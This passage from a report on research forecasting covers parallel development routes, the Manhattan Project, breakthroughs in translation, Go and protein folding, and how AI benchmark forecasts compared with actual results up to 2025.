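The fall from 72 years to 6.2 assumes that the routes are independent, but real routes share obstacles. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the disease leaves no detectable trace in the blood. If so, all four routes fail. Allowing for this raises the median only from 1.5 years to 2.5, but there is no longer any date by which arrival is 90% likely, because there is a one in four chance of never arriving. Adding more routes of the same kind can't remove that chance. Multiplying the survival functions also overstates the gain if one unknown rate governs all the routes.

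*Technology Forecasting* gives an example of a shared obstacle from genetics. One proposed way to produce human genomes with chosen traits is to select embryos over many generations in the laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again, for which, according to the essay, there is probably only one effective procedure. Writing a genome from scratch requires joining pieces of DNA, which can be done in many ways. Embryo selection had a considerable head start, but the author bet on writing genomes because researchers who get stuck on one method can switch to another.

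Routes also draw on the same money and talent. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget, and running four routes at once makes each four times slower. On the curve above, the median is then about six years and the 90th percentile about 25. That is still better than putting everything into one route, but the median is now only two years shorter, instead of six and a half.

Whether splitting the budget helps depends on how uncertain each route is. If a fully funded route has the same known chance of success every year, and a quarter of the money gives a quarter of that chance, splitting makes no difference. If each route is certain to take eight years of full-time work, splitting the budget four ways means that all four will take 32 years. Running routes side by side saves time when nobody can tell the quick ones from the slow ones in advance.

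Another disadvantage of an unknown route is that somebody has to find it before it can help. Suppose there is one known route with a median of eight years, and researchers will discover a second, independent and equally good route in ten years. The median stays at eight years because the discovery comes later than that, but the 90th percentile falls from 72 years to about 23. If the discovery comes after five years instead, the median falls to about six.

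Unknown routes change a forecast for the next two or three years very little, but they make a wait of several decades much less likely, unless the long wait would be caused by an obstacle that every route shares.

How we define the goal also matters, because a goal that specifies a method can be reached by only one route. Ignition at NIF had to wait for NIF's laser, whatever happened at other fusion laboratories. Forecasts of when a particular design will work should therefore give more weight to obstacles than forecasts of when any method will achieve the same result. People can easily confuse the two, for example by treating the company's schedule as a forecast of when patients will have a test.

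### Running several routes at once

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), by the economist Richard Nelson, starts from the kind of unreliable early estimates that Marshall and Meckling had found in weapons development. If nobody can tell at the start which design is best, a developer can begin several, learn from the early work, and drop all but the most promising. Nelson argued that this pays when the early work is cheap compared with the full programme and quickly improves the estimates.

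The planners who picked the lowest of three estimates expected to need 7.5 years but took ten, as they would have on any of the routes. Suppose instead that the routes' true times vary independently around ten years, with a standard deviation of three. If the planners pursue all three routes at once, the first will finish after about 7.5 years on average. They then save the roughly 2.5 years that the lowest estimate only appeared to save, although they may have to pay for three projects.

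Nelson's approach costs less because the developer abandons the weaker designs early. But it gives less protection against obstacles that appear late, as several did at NIF, because the alternatives may be gone by then.

Developing several designs in parallel can protect against unknown unknowns, which nobody can list and prepare for in advance. Developers can do this without knowing what will go wrong with each design, as long as they think the same problem is unlikely to ruin all of them.

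### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows that surprises can both delay research and speed it up. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so physicists would have to make it in reactors.

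In 1942, nobody knew which method would produce enough of either material, so the project's leaders backed several at once. Some teams tried to separate uranium with centrifuges, others by pushing a uranium gas through porous barriers, and others by bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. Another group worked on reactors for plutonium. The leaders dropped the centrifuges before the end of the year. In 1944 they added a method the Navy had been developing, which used a temperature difference to separate uranium.

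The uranium methods turned out to be complementary. The Navy's method could enrich uranium only slightly, the barriers were difficult to make, and the magnets worked slowly. By the spring of 1945, engineers were running the plants in series, with each plant's product feeding the next. Together they produced enough uranium-235 for a bomb by that summer, sooner than the magnets could have alone. A forecaster who expected only one method to succeed would have missed the possibility of combining them.

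The plutonium work ran into two unpleasant surprises. The first large production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, lost power within hours of starting up in September 1944. The reaction was producing xenon-135, which absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor going. This was a shared obstacle, since every plutonium bomb depended on Hanford. As a precaution, engineers from the chemical company DuPont had built about 500 more fuel channels than the 1,500 in the physicists' design, without knowing what they would need them for. Filling the extra channels gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

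The other surprise made a bomb design unworkable. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico had planned a bomb in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another to start the explosion. The pieces had to meet before a stray neutron set off the chain reaction, or the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. In the spring of 1944, the physicist Emilio Segrè measured the first samples of plutonium from a reactor and found that they gave off far more neutrons than the earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The cause was plutonium-240, an isotope that forms when ordinary plutonium absorbs a neutron inside the reactor. With so many stray neutrons, no practical gun could bring the pieces together fast enough.

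The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned the year before that plutonium-240 might form and cause this problem, so for him it was a known unknown. But nobody could measure the isotope's effect until a reactor had made some plutonium. In July 1944, the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun.

The laboratory already had another route under way. Since 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had led a small group working on implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from every side. Implosion brings the material together much faster than a gun can, so stray neutrons have less time to spoil the explosion. It was also much harder to get right, because the squeeze had to be almost perfectly even, and many colleagues had doubted that it would work. In August 1944, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised much of the staff around it. The laboratory successfully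 tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, almost exactly a year after the decision to abandon the gun.

Implosion did more to limit a delay than to bring an early finish, since the staff spent that year replacing a design they had expected to be simple. But it also needed less plutonium per bomb, the sort of unplanned benefit Hirschman had in mind. The gun still worked for uranium-235, which gives off far fewer stray neutrons, and the United States used a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the implosion test. Even if implosion had failed, the plutonium isotope would not have kept the project from producing a bomb that summer.

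The project is famous because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often an alternative will be ready when the main design fails. Its leaders had about two billion dollars and first claim on scarce materials and engineers, which let them pursue several routes at once without slowing any of them down. Few research programmes have those resources. But a field can also get parallel routes without such a sponsor if separate laboratories choose different methods for their own reasons. A forecaster who follows only the best-known laboratory will then miss some of the ways the field could reach its goal early.

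## Which hard problems were solved by a method outside the original plan?

The leaders of the Manhattan Project chose their alternatives themselves. But in machine translation, the board game Go and the prediction of protein shapes, the method that worked came from outside the plans most researchers were following. These researchers had tried to write down what a translator or a Go player knows, or to calculate how the atoms of a protein move. Programs that learned from examples succeeded instead.

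### Translation and common sense

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes its dictionary, which held only 250 word stems and endings. Each had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers, and six rules used the codes to choose an equivalent and put the words in order. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". One rule made the computer check the code of the ending that followed, and it chose "angle" if the ending was *-a*.

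The plan was to add more words and more rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might be translating several languages in important fields. One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though it isn't clear that Dostert gave that figure. The developers thought their computer was "overdesigned" for translation and expected later systems to run on special-purpose machines.

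The best-known objection came from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the field's first conference in 1952. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

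In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. The story about the toy box doesn't include the size of anything, so reading more of it doesn't help.

His colleagues asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine.

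Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. He presented this as the view of a small but growing minority. Oettinger (1963) agreed with his main criticisms, and in 1966 a US government committee was so sceptical about machine translation that the government cut most of the field's funding.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build something like the encyclopedia Bar-Hillel had dismissed. His team in Texas entered everyday facts by hand into a system called Cyc, in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Two years later, Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts, roughly a hundred times as many, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. It found some commercial uses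 but never became the basis for machine translation. Bar-Hillel seems to have been right that people couldn't practically write down all the knowledge a translator needs.

In the late 1980s, a group at IBM used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate how often each French word corresponds to each English one, rather than writing the rules of translation by hand. Google began offering free translation based on similar statistics in 2006, and started replacing that method with neural networks in 2016. A neural network is a program containing many numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's output matches the examples its developers provide.

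At first, these systems translated well without solving Bar-Hillel's problem. In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested neural translation systems from around 2020 on 1,200 Chinese examples, each with one sensible English translation and one that defied common sense. One sentence could mean either that a watch ran for three minutes or that it walked for three minutes. The systems preferred the sensible version at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet by then, some tests suggested that machine translation was approaching professional quality. Bar-Hillel had allowed that such sentences might be rare in scientific texts, so a system could improve a great deal before it needed to handle them.

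Language models did better on these examples. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in a huge amount of general text. To predict well, it has to learn something about which things fit inside which, even though nobody enters those facts. In the same study, BERT-large, a 2018 language model, picked the sensible English version 71% of the time. It was given only the English, and the few examples that required the Chinese were left out. Liu, Wang and colleagues later confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that translation systems benefit from knowledge learned this way.

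Weaver and Bar-Hillel were therefore both partly right. A language model uses the surrounding words to choose a meaning, as Weaver proposed. But its information about the sizes of boxes and pens comes from outside the passage, as Bar-Hillel said it must. He mistakenly assumed that somebody would have to supply that information fact by fact.

### How language models defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge

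In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called his test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an earlier example by Terry Winograd. A program that guesses gets half the answers right, and people get about 95%.

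Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They had thought the inferences it required were far beyond the technology of the time. At the only official competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-entered knowledge that covered only the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

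*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original set of Winograd schemas, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful systems used language models, commonly by replacing the pronoun with each noun and choosing the version to which the model assigned a higher probability. Researchers also trained the models further on large numbers of similar sentences.

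Bigger models were only part of the reason the Winograd Schema Challenge was solved. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than always giving the most frequent answer on a version of the test that asked whether one sentence followed from another. Kocijan and colleagues made the examples much easier for a model by turning them back into a choice between two nouns. In 2020, however, OpenAI's much larger model GPT-3 scored about 88% on the standard set without any special training for it. That suggests scale could replace most of the work specific to this test, though some of the sentences may have been in GPT-3's training data.

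Several people had predicted something like this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who coined Hofstadter's law, warned in an email that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. Another researcher thought a clever graduate student could crack it with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. So the shortcut was a known unknown for Hofstadter, though he couldn't say when it would come or exactly how it would work.

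Kocijan and colleagues attributed their surprise to an assumption the test's creators had made, that a computer would need common sense to work out what a pronoun means because people do. In forecasting terms, the creators had added a very difficult step to the only route they considered, then estimated how long that step would take. Forecasters can make the same mistake whenever they treat the way people do a task as the only way to do it.

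They also argued that the problem of common sense remained. About 14% of the sentences in the main set were easy to solve from word associations alone. For example, people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. When other researchers tightened the scoring and the training conditions, performance dropped significantly. But that criticism applied to models trained specifically for the test. The general language models that followed are much stronger and depend less on such training. Models passed the test before they had the common sense it was meant to measure.

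### How far has translation come?

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, asked professional annotators to rate human and machine translations. The human translations were in the top-rated group for only six of the 15 language pairs. The best system, Google's general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other systems in 14 pairs.

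These results contradict Bar-Hillel's "never", at least for ordinary texts and for the translators who took part. According to Time's *Science*, he had also given up all hope that a machine could translate real literature acceptably. Literary texts were the easiest kind in the 2025 evaluation, but this doesn't fully refute him. Kocmi and colleagues deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social media texts, and had too few literary texts to do the same. The English literary text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site.

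The best systems still had trouble with non-standard language, specialised terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Because they learn from examples instead of rules, they also struggle with languages that have little text to learn from, the subject of the May 2026 paper *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*

The newest systems rely even more on general methods. Wu, Troshin and colleagues entered all 23 translation directions of this year's competition (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Their language models write a series of candidate translations, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

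Most of the delay came from a lack of scale. Weaver had proposed using context in 1949, and by 1952 researchers had mentioned a "learning organ" as an alternative to listing everything, though they noted that its construction was still rudimentary. But the fast memory used in the 1954 demonstration held only about nine kilobytes, and no large collection of machine-readable text existed. New ideas also mattered, including the transformer, a 2017 network design that can relate every word in a passage to every other and that computers can train efficiently on huge amounts of text.

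### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory. Chess programs look ahead through many sequences of moves and score the resulting positions with a formula. This worked badly in Go because a player typically has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a formula that reliably showed who was winning. Programmers therefore tried to encode what good players know, such as useful patterns of stones and how to judge which groups will survive.

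In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a New York Times reporter that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter looked back on this forecast nearly twenty years later in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s, thought that brute-force search was worthless in Go and that a program would have to play like a person.

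In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom found a way to judge Go positions without a formula. His program Crazy Stone finished the game from a given position thousands of times, choosing moves largely at random, and counted how often each side won. It spent more of these trial games on moves that had done well so far, but still tried the others occasionally. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, doesn't require the programmer to know what a good position looks like.

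Within three years, programs of this kind could beat top players on a small 9 by 9 board. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, the developers of one such program, Fuego, describe its August 2009 game against the Taiwanese professional Chou Chun-hsun. They write that Fuego "knew nothing about the game beyond the basic rules".

The full board remained much harder. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat a former champion, Yoshio Ishida, but only with a four-stone head start, a large handicap. In 2014 Coulom guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

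It took less than two. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

DeepMind's researchers had added neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. They trained one network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, until it could often predict the next move. They improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They then used the resulting games to train a second network, which estimated who would win from a given position. The search used the first network to choose which moves to consider, and the second in place of a formula for judging positions, which nobody had been able to write.

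AlphaGo needed a lot of computing power, but its advantage came mostly from its neural networks, and its opponents couldn't have caught up through more hardware alone. A version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The version that played Fan Hui used well over a thousand processors and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, so the extra hardware did help. Training the networks took several weeks on 50 graphics processors, which would have been far beyond a Go programmer's reach in 1997.

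The main ideas were older than the forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that programmers would have to either formalise the principles of Go strategy or design a program that could learn. In 1993, four years before Hut's remark, the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that chose its moves by playing random games. It played like a beginner, so a forecaster who knew about it could easily have dismissed it.

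AlphaGo's successors can beat any human who plays normally, but they don't judge every position correctly. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a strong program built on similar principles to AlphaGo. This revealed that KataGo often misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer during play.

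### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can return to its working shape by itself. This suggested that scientists could predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone. They could measure shapes in the laboratory, for example by firing X-rays at protein crystals, but a single protein could take years.

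The obvious plan for predicting a protein's shape was to calculate the forces between its atoms and find the shape with the lowest energy. But a chain of 100 amino acids would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes even if each amino acid could take just three positions. Simulating the folding avoids checking them all, but each step of the simulation can cover only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Even a protein that folds in ten microseconds, which is unusually fast, takes about five billion steps.

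In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on Blue Gene, a supercomputer for studying how proteins fold. The first Blue Gene became the fastest computer in the world in 2004, though at less than a tenth of the planned speed, and scientists used it for many kinds of research. The project didn't lead to a general way of predicting protein shapes. In 2011 another team simulated the folding of 12 small proteins, of up to 80 amino acids, on a machine designed for such simulations. So simulating the physics did work, but only for proteins much smaller than most that interest biologists.

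Progress in this field is unusually easy to measure because a blind trial called CASP has tested predictions every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and give the sequences to researchers, who submit predictions of the shapes. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions, using four definitions of "close". A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

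The table shows the best group's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose shape could serve as a template.

| CASP round | Best group's median score on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | about 30 to 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 |

DeepMind built both AlphaFold systems. AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes along with a change in the other, because otherwise the protein would stop working. Amino acids that change together during evolution are therefore probably neighbours. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 known protein shapes to predict the position of every atom, without simulating the folding.

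Researchers had tried finding neighbours in this way in the early 1990s, and around 2011 better statistics and larger databases made it work well for some proteins. By 2016, other groups had combined it with neural networks. A careful forecaster could have named the ingredients several years in advance, but would have had little reason to expect scores to jump from 40 to 87 within four years. Anyone who extended the trend from 2006 to 2014 would have predicted almost no progress.

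Scale helped mainly through data. The public collection of protein shapes began with seven entries in 1971, and thousands of laboratories took half a century to expand it to 170,000. Cheap DNA sequencing filled the other databases. DeepMind used comparatively little computing, training AlphaFold 2 in less than two weeks on 128 cores of its specialised chips. Between the 2018 and 2020 rounds, the collection of known shapes grew by less than a fifth, so most of the improvement in those two years came from better design.

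AlphaFold 2 did not explain how a protein folds, which was the problem the physicists had set themselves. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have no fixed shape. It is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. In the 2024 CASP round, the best groups predicted the shapes of most single proteins well but still struggled with some combinations of proteins, such as antibodies attached to their targets, and with RNA molecules unlike any whose shape is known.

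### Late against the first forecasts, early against the last

The three cases only partly support the claim that breakthroughs of this kind come later than the first forecasts and earlier than the last ones.

| Goal | Early forecast | Last forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1954: three to five years | 1962: never as good as a qualified translator | By 2025, often rated as highly as human translations or higher |
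| Beating a top Go player | No well-known dated forecast | 1997: a hundred years or more; 2014: about ten years | 2016 |
| Predicting protein shapes | 1999: five years for a computer to study folding | No well-known dated forecast | 2020 |

Only translation has forecasts of both kinds, and how late it was depends on what Dostert meant. The US Air Force used a computer to translate Russian scientific texts from 1970, 16 years after the demonstration. If he meant free translation between many languages, that took until about 2006, ten times as long as his longer estimate. IBM's forecast was about building a computer, so we can't infer from it when anyone expected to predict protein shapes. After AlphaFold 2 succeeded, the biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime. Her remark gives some idea of the earlier mood, but it is a recollection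 rather than a forecast made at the time.

The second half of the pattern also has a mathematical reason. A forecast made shortly before a breakthrough can't give a date that is much too early, because the date has to lie in the future. In 2014, Go was two years away from being solved, so a forecast could be at most two years too early, but it could be any number of years too late.

Suppose every open problem has a 10% chance of being solved each year, and forecasters know this. Their median forecast for each problem will be about 6.6 years. In the next two years, 19% of the problems will be solved, all at least four and a half years before the median date. If we look only at those problems, the forecasters will seem much too pessimistic, even though their forecasts were correct.

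Coulom's guess of ten years doesn't show that he was biased. If he meant it as a median, he might have thought there was a 10% or 15% chance of success within two years, and we can't tell from one case whether that was too low. Hut's forecast is harder to defend. Even if his hundred years was a median and he thought success was equally likely each year, he would have given only about a 12% chance of success by 2016. An unlucky forecaster could still be wrong at those odds. Hut was an astrophysicist, and people remember his remark because it turned out so badly.

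Bar-Hillel's case is different because he gave an argument, so we can check which part failed. He correctly identified what a translator needs to know, and he was right that nobody could enter it all by hand. But he concluded from this that no machine would ever have that knowledge. His 1962 article also described a feeling that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". That was a much better forecast than "never", because the approach did change radically.

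### What a fair sample would look like

Like the Manhattan Project, these three problems are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they can't show how common shortcuts are.

The three cases aren't independent surprises. In each, researchers expected to spell out the rules for a task, but neural networks learned it from a large store of examples that other people had produced for other reasons. A forecaster in 1990 who failed to foresee how far neural networks would go would have been wrong about all three because of a single unknown unknown, much as one shared obstacle can block several routes. If we count them as three separate cases, we will overestimate how often such surprises arise. But we should also expect the next general method, if there is one, to bring forward the solutions to many problems at once.

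A fair sample would start with a list of open problems drawn up before anyone knew which would be solved. Each problem would need a precise goal, a record of the method most researchers planned to use, and dated forecasts from people working on it. Someone would then check every problem after the same number of years, including abandoned ones, and record whether the planned method had solved it, another method had, or it was still open. They would group together problems solved by the same method.

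Such a sample would have to be large. If shortcuts solved three of thirty independent problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

No method from outside the field has yet solved the problem of making an HIV vaccine. In April 1984, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Trials began in 1987, but no vaccine has worked well enough to be licensed. The virus mutates so fast that the immune system struggles to keep up, and it hides inside the DNA of the cells it infects. Laboratories have tried many designs, and general methods from outside the field, including cheap genetic sequencing and messenger RNA vaccines, have made new designs much quicker to produce. But every design so far has faced the same two difficulties.

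Whether HIV research has found a shortcut also depends on how we define the goal. Researchers have found no shortcut to a vaccine in four decades, but they have found another way to protect people from HIV with occasional injections. In a 2024 trial of lenacapavir, a drug injected twice a year, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received it became infected.

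## Has AI surprised its forecasters more by being late or by being early?

AI comes closer than most fields to the fair sample described above, because forecasters have made numerical predictions about fixed tests before anyone knew the results. Those who did so in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated progress. Since late 2024, forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it, sometimes in the same questionnaire.

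The field's founders expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave no probabilities, and people remember these forecasts, like Hut's about Go, because they failed.

### The MATH contest

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 school mathematics competition problems for comparing AI systems. The best model they tested got 6.9% right. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with size as it had so far. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that relying on scale alone would be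 impractical and that researchers would probably need new algorithms.

That August, Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. For MATH they expected 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. The best score by 30 June 2022 was 50.3%.

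Google announced that result on the day of the deadline. Its researchers had further trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The new model, Minerva, wrote out its working before answering. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, by Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022), shows how much each change added. PaLM scored 8.8% by itself. The extra training raised this to 33.6%, and adding voting raised it to 50.3%. Size mattered too, since a version with 8 billion parameters reached only 25.4% with the same kind of training and voting.

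Hendrycks and colleagues were right that scale alone wouldn't be enough, but the missing ideas were simple and arrived within about fifteen months. They had tried letting models write out their working, but this made the answers worse. In early 2022, after the contest had stopped taking forecasts, Google researchers showed that writing out the working helped once models were large enough, and that taking a vote among several answers helped further. These ideas were unknown unknowns for most people forecasting in 2021, and they sped up progress.

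The deadline also affected whether the forecast turned out too high or too low. The day before Google's announcement, the record was still about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too optimistic if Steinhardt had chosen 29 June.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected a score of 57.1% and the actual score was 68%. Models also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in short videos, but somewhat worse at recognising photographs that someone had altered to fool them.

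The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the forecasts. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains some of this but probably not all. Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026. Looking at progress on earlier tests might have helped them. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7% to 49% within about a year.

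In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June. The best MATH score reached 69.6%, a little below his median. GPT-4 beat his median on MMLU, but he had given a 34% chance of a result at least that good. He had also listed developments that could improve MATH scores, and most of them happened, although he had expected only some to. He forgot that bigger models would also train on more data.

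Two forecasts aren't enough to establish skill, and Steinhardt had an easier job than the forecasters of 2021. Once Minerva existed, its methods were known unknowns, and he could estimate how much more researchers would get out of them. But Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month longer than he did, again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in the same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

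Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

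| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. These dates were five and ten years too late, though both groups made their forecasts less than three years before the event.

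Like translation, Go and protein shapes, these four results weren't independent surprises, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. Even so, a group that gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance can't have given more than a 2.3% chance to all four happening.

Some of the superforecasters' errors came from missing recent news. In the tournament's first stage, they gave about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in the second stage.

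Forecasters in the same tournament made errors in the other direction. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated at least thirtyfold how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

These errors help distinguish a forecaster's bias from a difference between fields, the problem raised at the start of the report. The superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did and climate technology to progress faster than it did, so a general habit of optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors. In each field the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. But this comparison rests on six questions. Hydrogen plants also take years to build, while anyone can rerun a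 benchmark as soon as a new model comes out.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

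### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results. The organisers had recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, and the respondents were unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
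|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
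| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so as a group the respondents had judged their uncertainty about right.

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, can mislead because it combines two groups that missed in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement forecast well below the final result, and people who answered afterwards forecast slightly above it.

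Forecasters expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved, but the benchmark itself may be partly responsible. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that faulty problems had capped the scores, because estimates at the time were that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%.

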